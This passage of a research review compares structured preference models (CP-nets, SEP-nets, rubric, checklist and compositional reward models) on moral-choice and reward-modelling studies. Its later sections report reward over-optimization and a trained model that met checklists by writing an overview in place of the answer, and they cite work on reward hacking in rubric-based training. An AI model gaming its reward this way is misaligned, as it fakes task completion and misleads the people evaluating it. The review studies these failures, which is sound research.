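*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested a similar idea on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. An LLM first listed reasons for choosing each option and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. Each participant then made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about what they valued. One group could keep or remove each inference, while another could change its strength on a five-level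 scale.

Even without feedback, using the ten dimensions instead of ten random directions in the same data raised accuracy on new choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table shows how much feedback added. Participants also compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their feedback and one that did not. Positive ratings favor the first.

| Feedback | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Summary rating, dilemmas | Summary rating, films |
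|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Feedback improved accuracy in three of the four cases, and it helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from. It did not improve accuracy when participants kept or removed inferences about films, yet those participants clearly preferred the summary that used their feedback. A person's approval of a learned model is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate.

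The participants also couldn't add a condition to a value, because the model just adds up a person's weights on the ten dimensions. They could say that they value privacy less than the model estimated, but not that they value it only when a child is involved. A CP-net can show such a condition, and a cyclic CP-net can show a loop like the one about doses and warnings. Neither study tested whether people who see such a loop can say which of their rules they would give up.

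## Tests on decisions with a few named attributes

Structured models are most likely to succeed when a decision depends on a few attributes that researchers have already listed, because nobody has to find the attributes or recognize them in text. Researchers have tested such models on people's judgments about cutting in line, choosing between kidney patients and sharing out donated food. The structure made the models easier to read but did not clearly improve their predictions in any of the three cases.

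### When is it acceptable to cut in line?

Most rules have exceptions that nobody wrote down. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, give the example of a park that bans vehicles. Few people would apply the ban to an ambulance or a wheelchair, but they might want it to cover drones, which aren't really vehicles. The researchers studied a more familiar rule, "no cutting in line". In an earlier version of the paper, Awad and colleagues (2022) point out that a customer eating at a deli can usually go to the front for a glass of tap water but not for a soda, even if both take equally long.

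Ordinary CP-nets are awkward for such cases because they treat every variable as something to have a preference about. A chatbot can't choose whether a clinician or a lay reader asks about the painkiller, and the person in the medicine example has no reason to prefer one reader to the other. Awad and colleagues therefore extended CP-nets to SEP-nets, which have three kinds of variables:

- *Scenario variables* describe the situation, such as where the line is and why someone wants to cut it.
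- *Evaluation variables* record a person's estimates about the situation, such as how much worse off the people in line would be.
- *Preference variables* are the ones in an ordinary CP-net. The line-cutting net has only one, which is whether cutting is acceptable.

Awad and colleagues represent deliberation with arrows that run from the scenario variables to the evaluation variables, and from there to the preference. They represent a quick rule, such as "never at the airport", with an arrow straight from the scenario to the preference. In the painkiller example, the type of reader would be a scenario variable, the risk of that reader taking too many tablets would be an evaluation variable, and the warning would be a preference variable.

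The researchers recruited 407 people online in 2020 and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. They randomly assigned each person to a line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. There were 25 scenarios, with 12 at the deli, seven at the bathroom and six at the airport. In one, a customer had dropped his soup spoon, and in another, a diabetic customer urgently needed sugar. Participants said whether cutting in line was acceptable in each scenario at their location. They also rated how it would affect the line as a whole, the first, middle and last people in it, and the person cutting. Finally, they answered how likely the situation was and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut.

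No simple rule explained the answers. Many scenarios divided people, who would have agreed almost unanimously about each one if they had allowed cutting only for those who didn't want the line's main service. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone cutting correlated most strongly with people's judgments. The benefit to the person cutting had no clear effect. Judgments about the airport differed from those about the deli and the bathroom, and Awad and colleagues treat this difference as an effect of location. But location may not explain the whole difference, because the reasons for cutting also varied. For example, only the airport scenarios included someone whose flight leaves in 20 minutes.

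The researchers then tried to predict each yes-or-no judgment from the location, the reason for cutting and the participant's own ratings. They divided the data into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

For each scenario and rating question, their best net, SEP-Table, sorts the training answers into four groups, from the lowest ratings to the highest, and records whether most people in each group allowed cutting. Suppose a new participant thinks that the customer with the dropped spoon would barely affect the last person in line. The net counts the majority view of people who gave the spoon a similar rating as one vote. It leaves out the question about the benefit to the person cutting, so the other six of the seven questions each supply a vote. The majority decides the prediction, and the usual answer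 for that location breaks ties.

SEP-SVM replaces the counts with support vector machines (SVMs), a standard method for finding a boundary between two classes. XGBoost and random forests combine many decision trees.

| Model | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% | 22 milliseconds |
| XGBoost | 78.7% | 109 milliseconds |
| SEP-SVM | 78.3% | 259 milliseconds |
| Random forest | 76.5% | 303 milliseconds |
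| Group of 100 neural networks | 71.7% | 182 seconds |
| Single SVM | 71.2% | 6.2 seconds |

The published error rates imply that participants allowed cutting in about 42% of cases, so a program that always predicted "no" would be right about 58% of the time. All six models did better than that.

In a short summary by Awad and colleagues (2025), SEP-Table matched XGBoost's accuracy and trained faster. The text describes this result correctly, but the abstract says that "our model outperforms standard machine learning methods". SEP-Table had a slightly higher F1 score, another common measure, at 0.733 to 0.731, but both models' scores varied by about 0.04 between rounds of testing. Its training was 87 milliseconds faster, which hardly matters for a dataset of this size. The researchers also left the other methods on their default settings, so a tuned XGBoost might have outperformed SEP-Table.

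A tie is still a good result for SEP-Table because anyone can look up how it reached a prediction, while each XGBoost prediction combines many trees. But this is only a limited test of CP-nets. With a single preference variable, the net never has to compare outcomes that differ in several attributes, so it doesn't use chains of improving flips. The judgments did come from real people, whereas Guerin and colleagues tested their learned CP-nets on simulated buyers.

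The model also needs six ratings from a person to predict that person's answer to one yes-or-no question, and asking the question directly would be easier. The model would be more useful if an AI system could estimate the effects on the line by itself, but the test did not include this.

### Choosing between kidney patients

Cousins and colleagues tested their two-stage model, which turns each attribute into points and then compares the totals, on choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. In one study, 15 people compared patients described by their number of dependents, the years of life they would gain, how much they drank and how many crimes they had committed. In the other, 40 people compared patients described by the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their years on the waiting list, obesity and the hours they would work each week after the transplant.

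The researchers fitted a separate model to each person because moral judgments vary so much between people. They trained each model on a random 70% of the person's choices, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. They also created five simulated decision-makers, each of which made 1,000 choices using rules of thumb. The table shows average accuracy for their model and some of the alternatives.

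| Model | Study of 15 people | Study of 40 people | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic classifier (a weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Additive model with a curve for each attribute | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

In the final version, published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Cousins and colleagues say that their models "match or surpass" earlier ones in accuracy. That is a fair description, since the improvement over a simple weighted sum was at most one percentage point for real people.

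There may have been little room to improve predictions, because participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues sometimes changed their answers to hard questions, and no model can predict such changes reliably. A weighted sum also approximates many rules of thumb quite well. Suppose someone cares only whether a patient has any dependents. A model that adds a point for each dependent will agree with this person whenever only one of the two patients has any. It goes wrong when one patient has one dependent and the other has three, because it favors the second patient while the person sees no difference.

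Such rules matter more for the simulated decision-makers. One gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. It then adds random variation to the difference between the totals. If one patient is ahead by a point, it chooses that patient about 84% of the time, so even a program that knew the rules exactly would sometimes predict the wrong choice.

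The two-stage model beat the weighted sum by four points on these simulated choices. The researchers had built thresholds into the choices, so the gain shows that the model can learn thresholds, but not how common they are among real people. The test didn't cover conditional preferences, because the researchers did not let the rule for one attribute depend on another.

For the real participants, Cousins and colleagues allowed one attribute to change the rules for the others. But the published comparison does not include the same model with that option turned off, so it doesn't show whether the conditions helped. The additive model with curves has no conditions and did worse, but it also lacks their model's assumption that each attribute always counts in the same direction. Without that assumption, a few odd choices can lead a model to learn, for example, that 12 extra years of life are worse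 than ten, and this difference alone could explain the gap.

### The rules people say they use

The rules for the simulated decision-makers came from interviews. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 members of the US public to imagine helping a hospital committee write its rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first said which facts about a patient should count. They then chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained their reasons.

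Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise treated an attribute unevenly. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, and others gave priority only to patients with young dependents. The interviewers had told participants that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and several decided that time on the waiting list should count only once it reached that range. Participants also ranked attributes by importance, added up points for each patient, or used an attribute only to break ties.

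These accounts support the idea of a separate rule for each attribute. But several participants also ignored small differences, even in attributes they considered important, and such rules cannot fully capture this habit. Suppose someone ignores differences of less than three years of life. They treat gains of 10 and 12 years as equal, and gains of 12 and 14 years as equal, but prefer 14 to 10. No model that scores each patient separately can reproduce this, because if 10 scores the same as 12, and 12 the same as 14, then 10 must score the same as 14. The Bradley-Terry model has the same limit, as does a CP-net whose table ranks values from best to worst. The high accuracy on the kidney choices suggests that this limit may matter little in practice.

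People also used the same attribute for different reasons. Some participants considered a patient's drinking because it might predict whether the patient would take care of the new kidney. Others wanted to hold patients responsible for having damaged the old one. Both reasons count against a heavy drinker, but they can lead to different judgments about someone who drank heavily for years and has now stopped. A model given only the number of drinks per day cannot show which reason a person has.

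Four participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgments. The researchers had chosen two of the three pairs because people in Boerstler and colleagues' study often changed their minds about them, so easier choices would probably have led to fewer changes and less uncertainty. Participants also split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8 on those two pairs.

Interviews record the reasons people give, which may differ from what drives their choices, and three choices per person are too few to check whether they do. A better test would have people state their rules and then measure how well those rules predict many new choices.

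### Stated rules and learned models from the same people

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) ran such a test with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit that collects surplus food from shops and other donors and matches it with food pantries, shelters and similar organizations. Staff made these matches by hand, often choosing recipients for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organizations were getting 70% of the donations. The researchers had staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations help design a program to recommend where each donation should go.

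The researchers described each possible recipient by attributes such as travel time, its size, poverty in the area it served and how long ago it last received food. Participants spent about an hour on 40 to 50 random pairwise comparisons, thinking aloud as they chose. A program then fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices, using a model closely related to Bradley-Terry. The researchers also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the weighted sum predicted best.

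In another session of about an hour, participants wrote their own scoring rules. They decided how many points each value of an attribute should earn, tried the rules on three to five comparisons, and adjusted them. These rules were explicit but not conditional, since the points for one attribute did not depend on another. The learned models allowed one condition, the type of food. If a participant cared about it, the program fitted one model for common donations, such as bread, and another for uncommon ones, such as meat.

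Fifteen people completed both kinds of model, and 14 of them made 50 new comparisons to test them. The models learned from comparisons predicted an average of 83% of these choices, and the written rules predicted 78%. The learned model was more accurate for ten people and the written rules for three, with one tie. The differences could be large in either direction. For one volunteer, the learned model was right 56% of the time and the written rules 80%.

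The test favored the learned models partly because it used the same kind of question they had learned from. Also, 13 participants had answered another 50 to 100 comparisons after writing their rules, so their learned models could benefit from the thinking that went into the rules. One volunteer, for example, had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones. While writing her rules, she decided that size should not matter, and she then tried to apply that decision consistently in the new comparisons.

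Participants next chose the model that better represented their beliefs. They saw a graph of each model and the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant, without being told which model was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their written rules. Many who preferred the learned model had built it last, so it matched their current thinking. Some thought it balanced the attributes with more nuance, and some liked that its scores changed gradually, whereas the scores from their written rules often changed in steps.

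Four of the five who kept their written rules thought the rules were better than the learned models at weighing what mattered and leaving out what didn't. Some learned models had picked up patterns that their owners rejected, such as giving more points to larger organizations. The fifth, who ran a shelter and food pantry, kept his rules even though they predicted 76% of his choices and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions, and he did not trust his own comparisons.

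His decision raises a problem for every accuracy figure in these studies, because accuracy measures how well a model reproduces someone's choices, and that is the wrong target if the person thinks the choices were mistaken. Wojtowicz and colleagues likewise found that people could prefer a summary of their values that did not improve predictions. Neither result proves that the written rules were better, because people can also endorse a rule that they would reject after seeing its consequences.

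The two methods also brought out different priorities. One staff member pictured real deliveries and concentrated on travel time when she compared recipients, but gave more weight to income and poverty when she wrote rules. She chose the learned model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice, though the written rules appealed to her as a way to push herself beyond daily operations. Another participant found rules easier to write because they took the emotion out of the decision. A developer's choice of method may therefore influence which values the system learns.

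Using both methods seems better than using either alone. Writing rules helped people notice inconsistencies in their choices, and the comparisons gave them cases on which to test their rules. Using both takes longer, however. Only 15 of the 23 participants who began the study finished it, mostly because their schedules or jobs changed.

### Predicting cases unlike the training data

All these accuracy figures come from test cases that closely resemble the training cases. In the line-cutting study, about 100 people judged each scenario. When the program predicted one person's view of the dropped-spoon scenario, its training data already included about 80 other people's views of it.

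SEP-Table can only make predictions about scenarios in its training data, because it keeps separate counts for each reason for cutting in line. If a customer with a nosebleed wants a napkin, the net has no counts for nosebleeds and can't make a prediction, even if the participant has rated the effect on everyone in line. This is a surprising weakness in a model meant to capture how people handle unforeseen exceptions, but SEP-nets in general don't have to work this way. A version that pooled the ratings across scenarios could learn that people usually allow cutting when it harms nobody, and apply this to the nosebleed. The researchers could test it by training it on 24 scenarios and predicting judgments of the 25th. Holding out every airport scenario would be a harder test, since people judged the airport differently.

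The kidney tests used new pairs of patients, but the attributes, the person and the range of values were the same as in the training data. Some pairs may not have been new, because Boerstler and colleagues repeated certain questions in every session. If those repeats remained in the data, a random split would put some in the training set and some in the test set.

Testing on random cases can also hide a model's failure to learn a condition. Suppose someone's preference about years of life depends on whether the patient has dependents, and this changes their choice in 4% of random pairs. A model that misses the condition gets all of those pairs wrong but loses only four points of accuracy. It would be much less accurate in a hospital where such pairs were common. The models in the kidney studies, which differed little in overall accuracy, could therefore still differ a lot on particular kinds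 of patients.

The food study's researchers also ran the program on 1,760 real donations from 2018. The participants' models ranked the possible recipients for each donation, and the program combined the rankings by Borda count, giving some groups' rankings more weight than others. The program spread donations more evenly than the staff had and sent more to poorer areas, without hurting efficiency. Inequality fell from 68 to 42 on a scale where 0 means that every organization receives the same number of donations and 100 means that one receives them all. This shows that models built from simple comparisons can produce sensible results in a larger task. But the researchers measured the overall distribution, not whether each participant would have agreed with the individual matches.

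New facts are even harder for a model to handle, because it cannot use an attribute that was missing from its training data. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed said they might change their decision if they knew more about the patients. Cousins and colleagues add that choices about imaginary patients may differ from choices about real ones.

A more informative test would focus on cases where the possible rules disagree. If a person's choices fit both "years of life always matter" and "years of life matter only without dependents", the researchers could hold out all pairs in which both patients have dependents and differ mainly in the years they would gain. They could also ask the person to state the rule before seeing those pairs. They could then check whether a structured model had found the right condition, and whether the person's stated rule predicted the choices better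 than the model did.

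## Tests on reward models for language models

No published test seems to compare a CP-net with an ordinary reward model on LLM answers. The nearest evidence comes from reward models with some structure built in, such as a stated context, separate ratings or a rubric. This evidence is indirect because none of these models has a CP-net's tables, and few let a preference about one attribute depend on another attribute.

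A structured model can also score higher for reasons unrelated to its structure, such as more training labels, a stronger LLM as judge or more computation per answer. LLMs supplied many of the preferences in these studies, so a high score may show agreement with another LLM more than with people.

### Pairs that reverse with the context

Pitis and colleagues built a test on which a reward model can succeed only by using the context. One of their prompts requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and is better if the user wants nutritional facts. The other covers the economics of the pizza industry, and is better if the user cares about the effect on the food industry. Each pair of answers appears once with each of these contexts, so a model that ignores the context gets one right and one wrong.

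GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 of these examples. Some contexts are criteria, which state in a sentence what matters, and others are scenarios, which describe who is asking and why. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 examples from this collection and an ordinary preference dataset. The table shows how often four models picked the right answer when given the context. The last column shows results on another team's dataset, where the contexts are instructions to the chatbot.

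| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | Other team's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model before fine-tuning | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| 7B reward model after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Without the context, all four scored between 50% and 52%. With it, the 7B model reached 86.7% before it had seen any of the new labels, so most of the improvement on criteria came from the context. Fine-tuning added another 12 points, bringing the score to 98.5%. That score overstates the model's ability, because the same GPT-4 process produced the training and test examples and the researchers had designed the pairs to be easy once the context was clear. On the other team's pairs, the fine-tuned model still did best but got about one in five wrong.

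Reward models can also ignore a context that conflicts with what they usually reward. Pitis and colleagues took conversations from Arena, where people had chosen an answer, and added an instruction to give random ratings as part of a game of nonsense. A model that followed the instruction would agree with the human choice half the time. UltraRM, a larger reward model, agreed 71.8% of the time, close to its 77.1% without the instruction. The 7B model agreed 66.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 53.5% after it.

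They also told the models to reward bad answers, which should have pushed agreement with people's choices well below 50%. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell to 39.3%, but the fine-tuned model's fell only to 51.8%. The fine-tuned model had handled nearly all of GPT-4's reversals, but it did not reverse real people's choices when the context required it. Few users would write such an instruction, but the same weakness could lead a model to keep rewarding warnings after the prompt says that the reader is a clinician.

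### Guessing the context behind a real choice

Pitis and colleagues also tested the models on human preferences from Arena. Voters hadn't recorded who they were or what they wanted, so GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and both answers. On 1,000 comparisons, adding the guessed context raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%, a gain of nine pairs. The version without fine-tuning gained more, from 77.6% to 79.3%, so training on reversed pairs gave no advantage here.

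When GPT-4 wrote the context after also seeing which answer the voter had chosen, the fine-tuned model reached 90.9%. This figure measures how well the model follows a context that already reveals the voter's choice, and no real system would have that context before the person chose. Suppose a voter picks the painkiller answer that has no warning. GPT-4 sees the choice and writes that the user is a clinician who only needs the dose, and the reward model uses this context to predict that the voter preferred that answer. GPT-4 could have written an equally convincing context if the voter had clicked at random.

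The value of knowing the real context probably lies between the two results. Voters could settle this by writing a note about their situation before they saw the answers. Pitis and colleagues called for human data of this kind, but no follow-up from 2025 or 2026 seems to have collected it.

Developers sometimes know the context without asking. The researchers tested this case on 222 human comparisons grouped by aim, such as honesty or harmlessness. They told the model each group's aim, much as a developer might write one general instruction for a medical chatbot. Accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%, a difference of about seven pairs. The gain came from extra information about each pair, which an ordinary reward model could also use if it appeared in the prompt.

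A single context can also cover many prompts if it describes the user. Pitis and colleagues created five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. GPT-4 then wrote an inferred profile from a few of these choices, and the fine-tuned reward model used that inferred profile to predict other choices.

| Context given to the reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
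| Profile guessed from 2 comparisons | 63.7% |
| Profile guessed from 8 comparisons | 69.6% |
| Profile guessed from 32 comparisons | 76.2% |
| True profile | 80.3% |

Thirty-two comparisons gave 85% of the benefit of knowing the true profile. The results varied between users, and for one, 32 comparisons raised accuracy only from 53.0% to 60.5%. The same family of models simulated all five users and guessed their profiles, which probably made the guessing easier.

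*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such small numbers. Its theory predicts that choices alone don't contain enough information for a model to adapt to a person whose preferences differ from those in its training data. Simulations matched this prediction, and adding the time each person took to choose solved the problem. A slow choice presumably indicates that the person found the options nearly equal, which the choice alone doesn't show. The two results are compatible, because GPT-4 can use prior information about kinds of people, while the models in the simulations had only numbers.

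Newer tests control reversals more closely. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) changes some of a user's earlier choices so that the right prediction for a new pair reverses under the dataset's rules, then counts how often a personalized reward model changes its prediction. The count covers only pairs the model got right at first, so it needs to be read alongside ordinary accuracy. *PairPref* tests assistants instead of reward models and offers four replies to each request. One follows the user's lasting preference, one sets it aside and says so, one sets it aside without comment, and one answers a different request. These options distinguish an assistant that adapts to the situation from one that has lost track of the task. Either design could also test a CP-net, since both specify which condition should change the answer.

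### Fourteen features or one question

The compositional model from Go and colleagues, which weighs an LLM's ratings of 13 features, is closer to a list of attributes. The researchers added answer length as a 14th feature and compared this version with a standard reward model. They used 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, one of conversations with an AI assistant and one of replies to forum posts.

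They were mainly interested in *over-optimization*, which happens when a system raises a score so far that it no longer reflects quality. They measured it with *best-of-n* selection, in which a program generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As $n$ grows, the program has more chances to find an answer that scores well because of a flaw in the reward model.

There were too many answers to judge by hand, so a separate reward model stood in for people's true preferences, labeling the training pairs and scoring the selected answers. The table shows the correlation between this model's scores and those of each trained model as $n$ grew, where 1 means the two always rose together. It also shows how often Claude 2 chose the best of 16 answers over a randomly chosen one.

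| Model | Correlation, conversations | Correlation, forum | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Features rated by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard reward model, from Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because both models start from Flan-T5, an LLM with 3 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 is stronger, and because of its cost the researchers tested it only up to $n = 16$, where there is less over-optimization to detect, but tested the others up to 256. With Flan-T5, the compositional model was clearly harder to exploit on both datasets. Its win rate was much higher on conversations, but the difference on the forum data was within the margin of error.

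A further check suggests that the higher win rate came mostly from asking an LLM for ratings instead of fine-tuning it on the comparisons, and less from the list of features. When Go and colleagues had Flan-T5 rate only how helpful each answer was, that version won 70.7% of the time on conversations, compared with 74.2% for the full model and 58.8% for the standard one. The helpfulness rating alone therefore accounts for about 12 of the 15 points gained. Using six features did slightly better than using all 14, at 75.4%, though these differences are also within the margin of error.

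The researchers suspected that the standard model had too little data. In support of this, an ordinary reward model trained on larger datasets won 82.9% of the time on conversations and 61.9% on the forum data, ahead of the Flan-T5 features on both. Structure may therefore help most when comparisons are scarce. Two compositional models trained on separate data gave stable, similar scores once each had more than 500 comparisons, while standard models still disagreed considerably.

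The over-optimization results lack a similar check with a single question. Almost nothing about one fixed question is fitted to the training data, so it might have been just as hard to exploit as the full list.

The weights also don't reliably show what people value. Readability counted in an answer's favor when GPT-3.5 supplied the ratings (0.184) and against it when Flan-T5 did (−0.120), although the human choices were the same. Many of the features overlap, so the model can shift weight from one to another without changing its predictions much.

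### Training pairs that change one attribute

Structure can also go into the training data. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue that the usual comparisons are inherently limited evidence of what causes a preference, and they recommend targeted interventions. A swap is one such intervention.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train reward models on pairs that resemble swaps. Their method, Crome, starts with about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by AI. Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that should affect quality, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the chosen answer.

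Their theory explains why such pairs could teach a conditional preference. It assumes that the true reward adds up terms for single attributes and for products of two attributes. The painkiller scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for dose and warning fit this form. If $d$ is 1 when the answer gives the dose and $w$ is 1 when it has a warning, the score is

$$2 + d - w + 2dw.$$

Adding a warning raises the score by 1 when there is a dose and lowers it by 1 when there isn't. One swap with a dose and one without are enough to reveal this condition. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, with ideal swaps, the error depends mainly on the number of attributes that matter and grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant ones.

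In practice, though, Gemini selects the attributes and determines which version is better. If "includes a warning" were on its list, the procedure would treat every added warning as an improvement. The procedure could account for the condition only through a more careful attribute, such as "warns the reader when appropriate", and Gemini would have to identify correctly when a warning was appropriate.

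Text is also hard to change one attribute at a time. Making an answer clearer may make it longer, so a reward model could still learn to reward length. The theory assumes this away. Crome deals with it by adding pairs in which both answers appear under an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the two should tie. If the gap between their scores is $\Delta$, the training loss for a tie is

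$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A model that gives extra points for length is therefore penalized whenever the two answers differ in length, even if nobody has identified length as the problem.

The table compares three Bradley-Terry reward models built on the same 9-billion-parameter LLM. The rival method, RRM, adds pairs made from answers to other questions. RewardBench is a standard test for reward models, and reWordBench alters its questions and answers in ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text.

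| Training data | New UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| With RRM's pairs | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| With Crome's pairs | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

On new pairs from the same source as the training data, Crome was slightly less accurate. It had an advantage only on different kinds of data. The tests on kidney choices and line-cutting used cases much like their training data, so they could have missed a similar benefit.

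Crome's advantage over RRM was uneven. On RewardBench, Crome was more accurate on safety questions (84% against 73%) but less accurate on difficult conversations (66% against 69%), where both methods still beat a model trained on the original data. When the models chose the best of 32 answers to harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time with Crome and 41.7% with RRM. That test used versions of the models that read two answers together.

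RRM also expanded the dataset to about 3.5 times its original size, so more data doesn't explain the gain over it. The quality of the rewriting LLM explains part of the gain. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B as the rewriting LLM, the version that takes both answers as input together saw its lead over RRM shrink from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. The remaining lead is reasonable evidence for the method itself.

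However, every version of Crome that included tied pairs was more robust than the version trained only on single-attribute swaps. The need for tied pairs is a practical difficulty for any method that relies on swaps between written answers, including methods for learning CP-nets. People didn't help make the new pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether human answers to such swaps would train a better model than human answers to ordinary comparisons.

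### Rubrics with and without a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues reported that training with rubrics improved a small LLM's score on medical conversations by up to 31% relative to training with a judge that had no rubric. The test was HealthBench, which scores answers on criteria written by physicians. But the LLM that wrote the rubrics was given a good reference answer to each question, which the judge without a rubric did not have.

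A smaller experiment separates these two advantages. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Did the reward draw on a reference answer? | Judge without a rubric | Judge with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Yes | 31.7% | 35.9% |

Rubrics added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. A reference answer alone added 7.8 points. The larger headline figure combines the effects of the rubrics and the reference answer.

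A stronger LLM doesn't seem to account for the rest of the improvement. When GPT-4o mini, which also acted as the judge, wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the trained model scored 32.7%. With rubrics from an open LLM with 7 billion parameters, it scored 31.9%. Both are far above 23.9%, although the setup differed slightly. Writing a rubric may help by giving the judge a fixed standard for all 16 answers it scores for each question, or simply by making the LLM do more work before scoring.

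The details of the structure mattered less than having criteria that fit the question. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. In another comparison, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the weights brought no visible benefit. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

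HealthBench may favor these models because it also grades with rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues therefore trained another model on science questions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Rubrics improved accuracy by up to 7% relative to the plain judge. This is better evidence of generalization, but these rubrics also drew on reference answers, and the gain over a judge that could see the reference answer was small. None of the baselines was a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the study does not show how either way of using an LLM judge compares with ordinary RLHF.

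### Checklists against trained reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) included trained reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. Given answers of varying quality to each instruction, a 72B LLM listed the ways an answer could fail and turned these into weighted yes/no requirements. The same LLM then scored pairs of answers on each requirement, with help from small programs for things code can check exactly, such as whether a keyword appears. They trained a 7B model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

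For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on other rewards, including those from Skywork, a reward model that ranked fourth on RewardBench at the time, and ArmoRM, the model with 19 objectives from Wang and colleagues. One of the "reward models" in the title is therefore already structured. IFEval measures how often an answer meets every formatting instruction in a prompt, and its looser version allows small differences in presentation. InFoBench measures the share of an instruction's requirements that the answer meets.

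| Source of the reward | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5% | 75.0% | 78.1% |
| Skywork | 68.0% | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| ArmoRM | 70.2% | 73.8% | 83.5% |
| 72B judge, four general criteria | 69.1% | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| 72B judge, no criteria | 68.9% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| 72B judge, checklist for each prompt | 72.6% | 77.3% | 84.1% |

The last two rows come closest to isolating the checklist's effect, since they use the same judge. The checklist added between 3.7 and 8.0 points. But it also required more computation, because the judge produced 25 scores for each checklist item, compared with 25 for the whole answer when there was no checklist. The checking programs gave a further advantage on the kinds of formatting rules that IFEval tests.

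The title claims more than the results support. Training with checklists beat training with ArmoRM by less than a point on InFoBench, and it did much worse than training with Skywork on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. Checklists were the only reward that improved the model on all five benchmarks, which is an advantage for a developer who wants no regressions. But three of the five measure whether an answer satisfies explicit constraints, which is almost exactly what a checklist rewards. The experiments used human preferences only indirectly, through the baseline reward models and some of the benchmarks.

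In early versions, the trained model sometimes satisfied the checklist by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues then added a requirement to every checklist, with the highest possible weight, that the answer address the request directly and suit its context. Scoring an answer on this general requirement takes something close to the overall judgment that a pairwise comparison provides.

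*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points to a related weakness. In its own rubrics, 90.2% of the criteria rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% rewarded its absence. The problems it found were milder on HealthBench, where 22.5% of criteria were about absence. The larger share of absence criteria may explain the difference. Two sets of rubrics can't establish this, but it is plausible because a model can meet many presence criteria just by writing more. The painkiller rule that an answer without a dose should have no warning is a criterion about absence, and an LLM listing what a good answer contains could easily leave it out.

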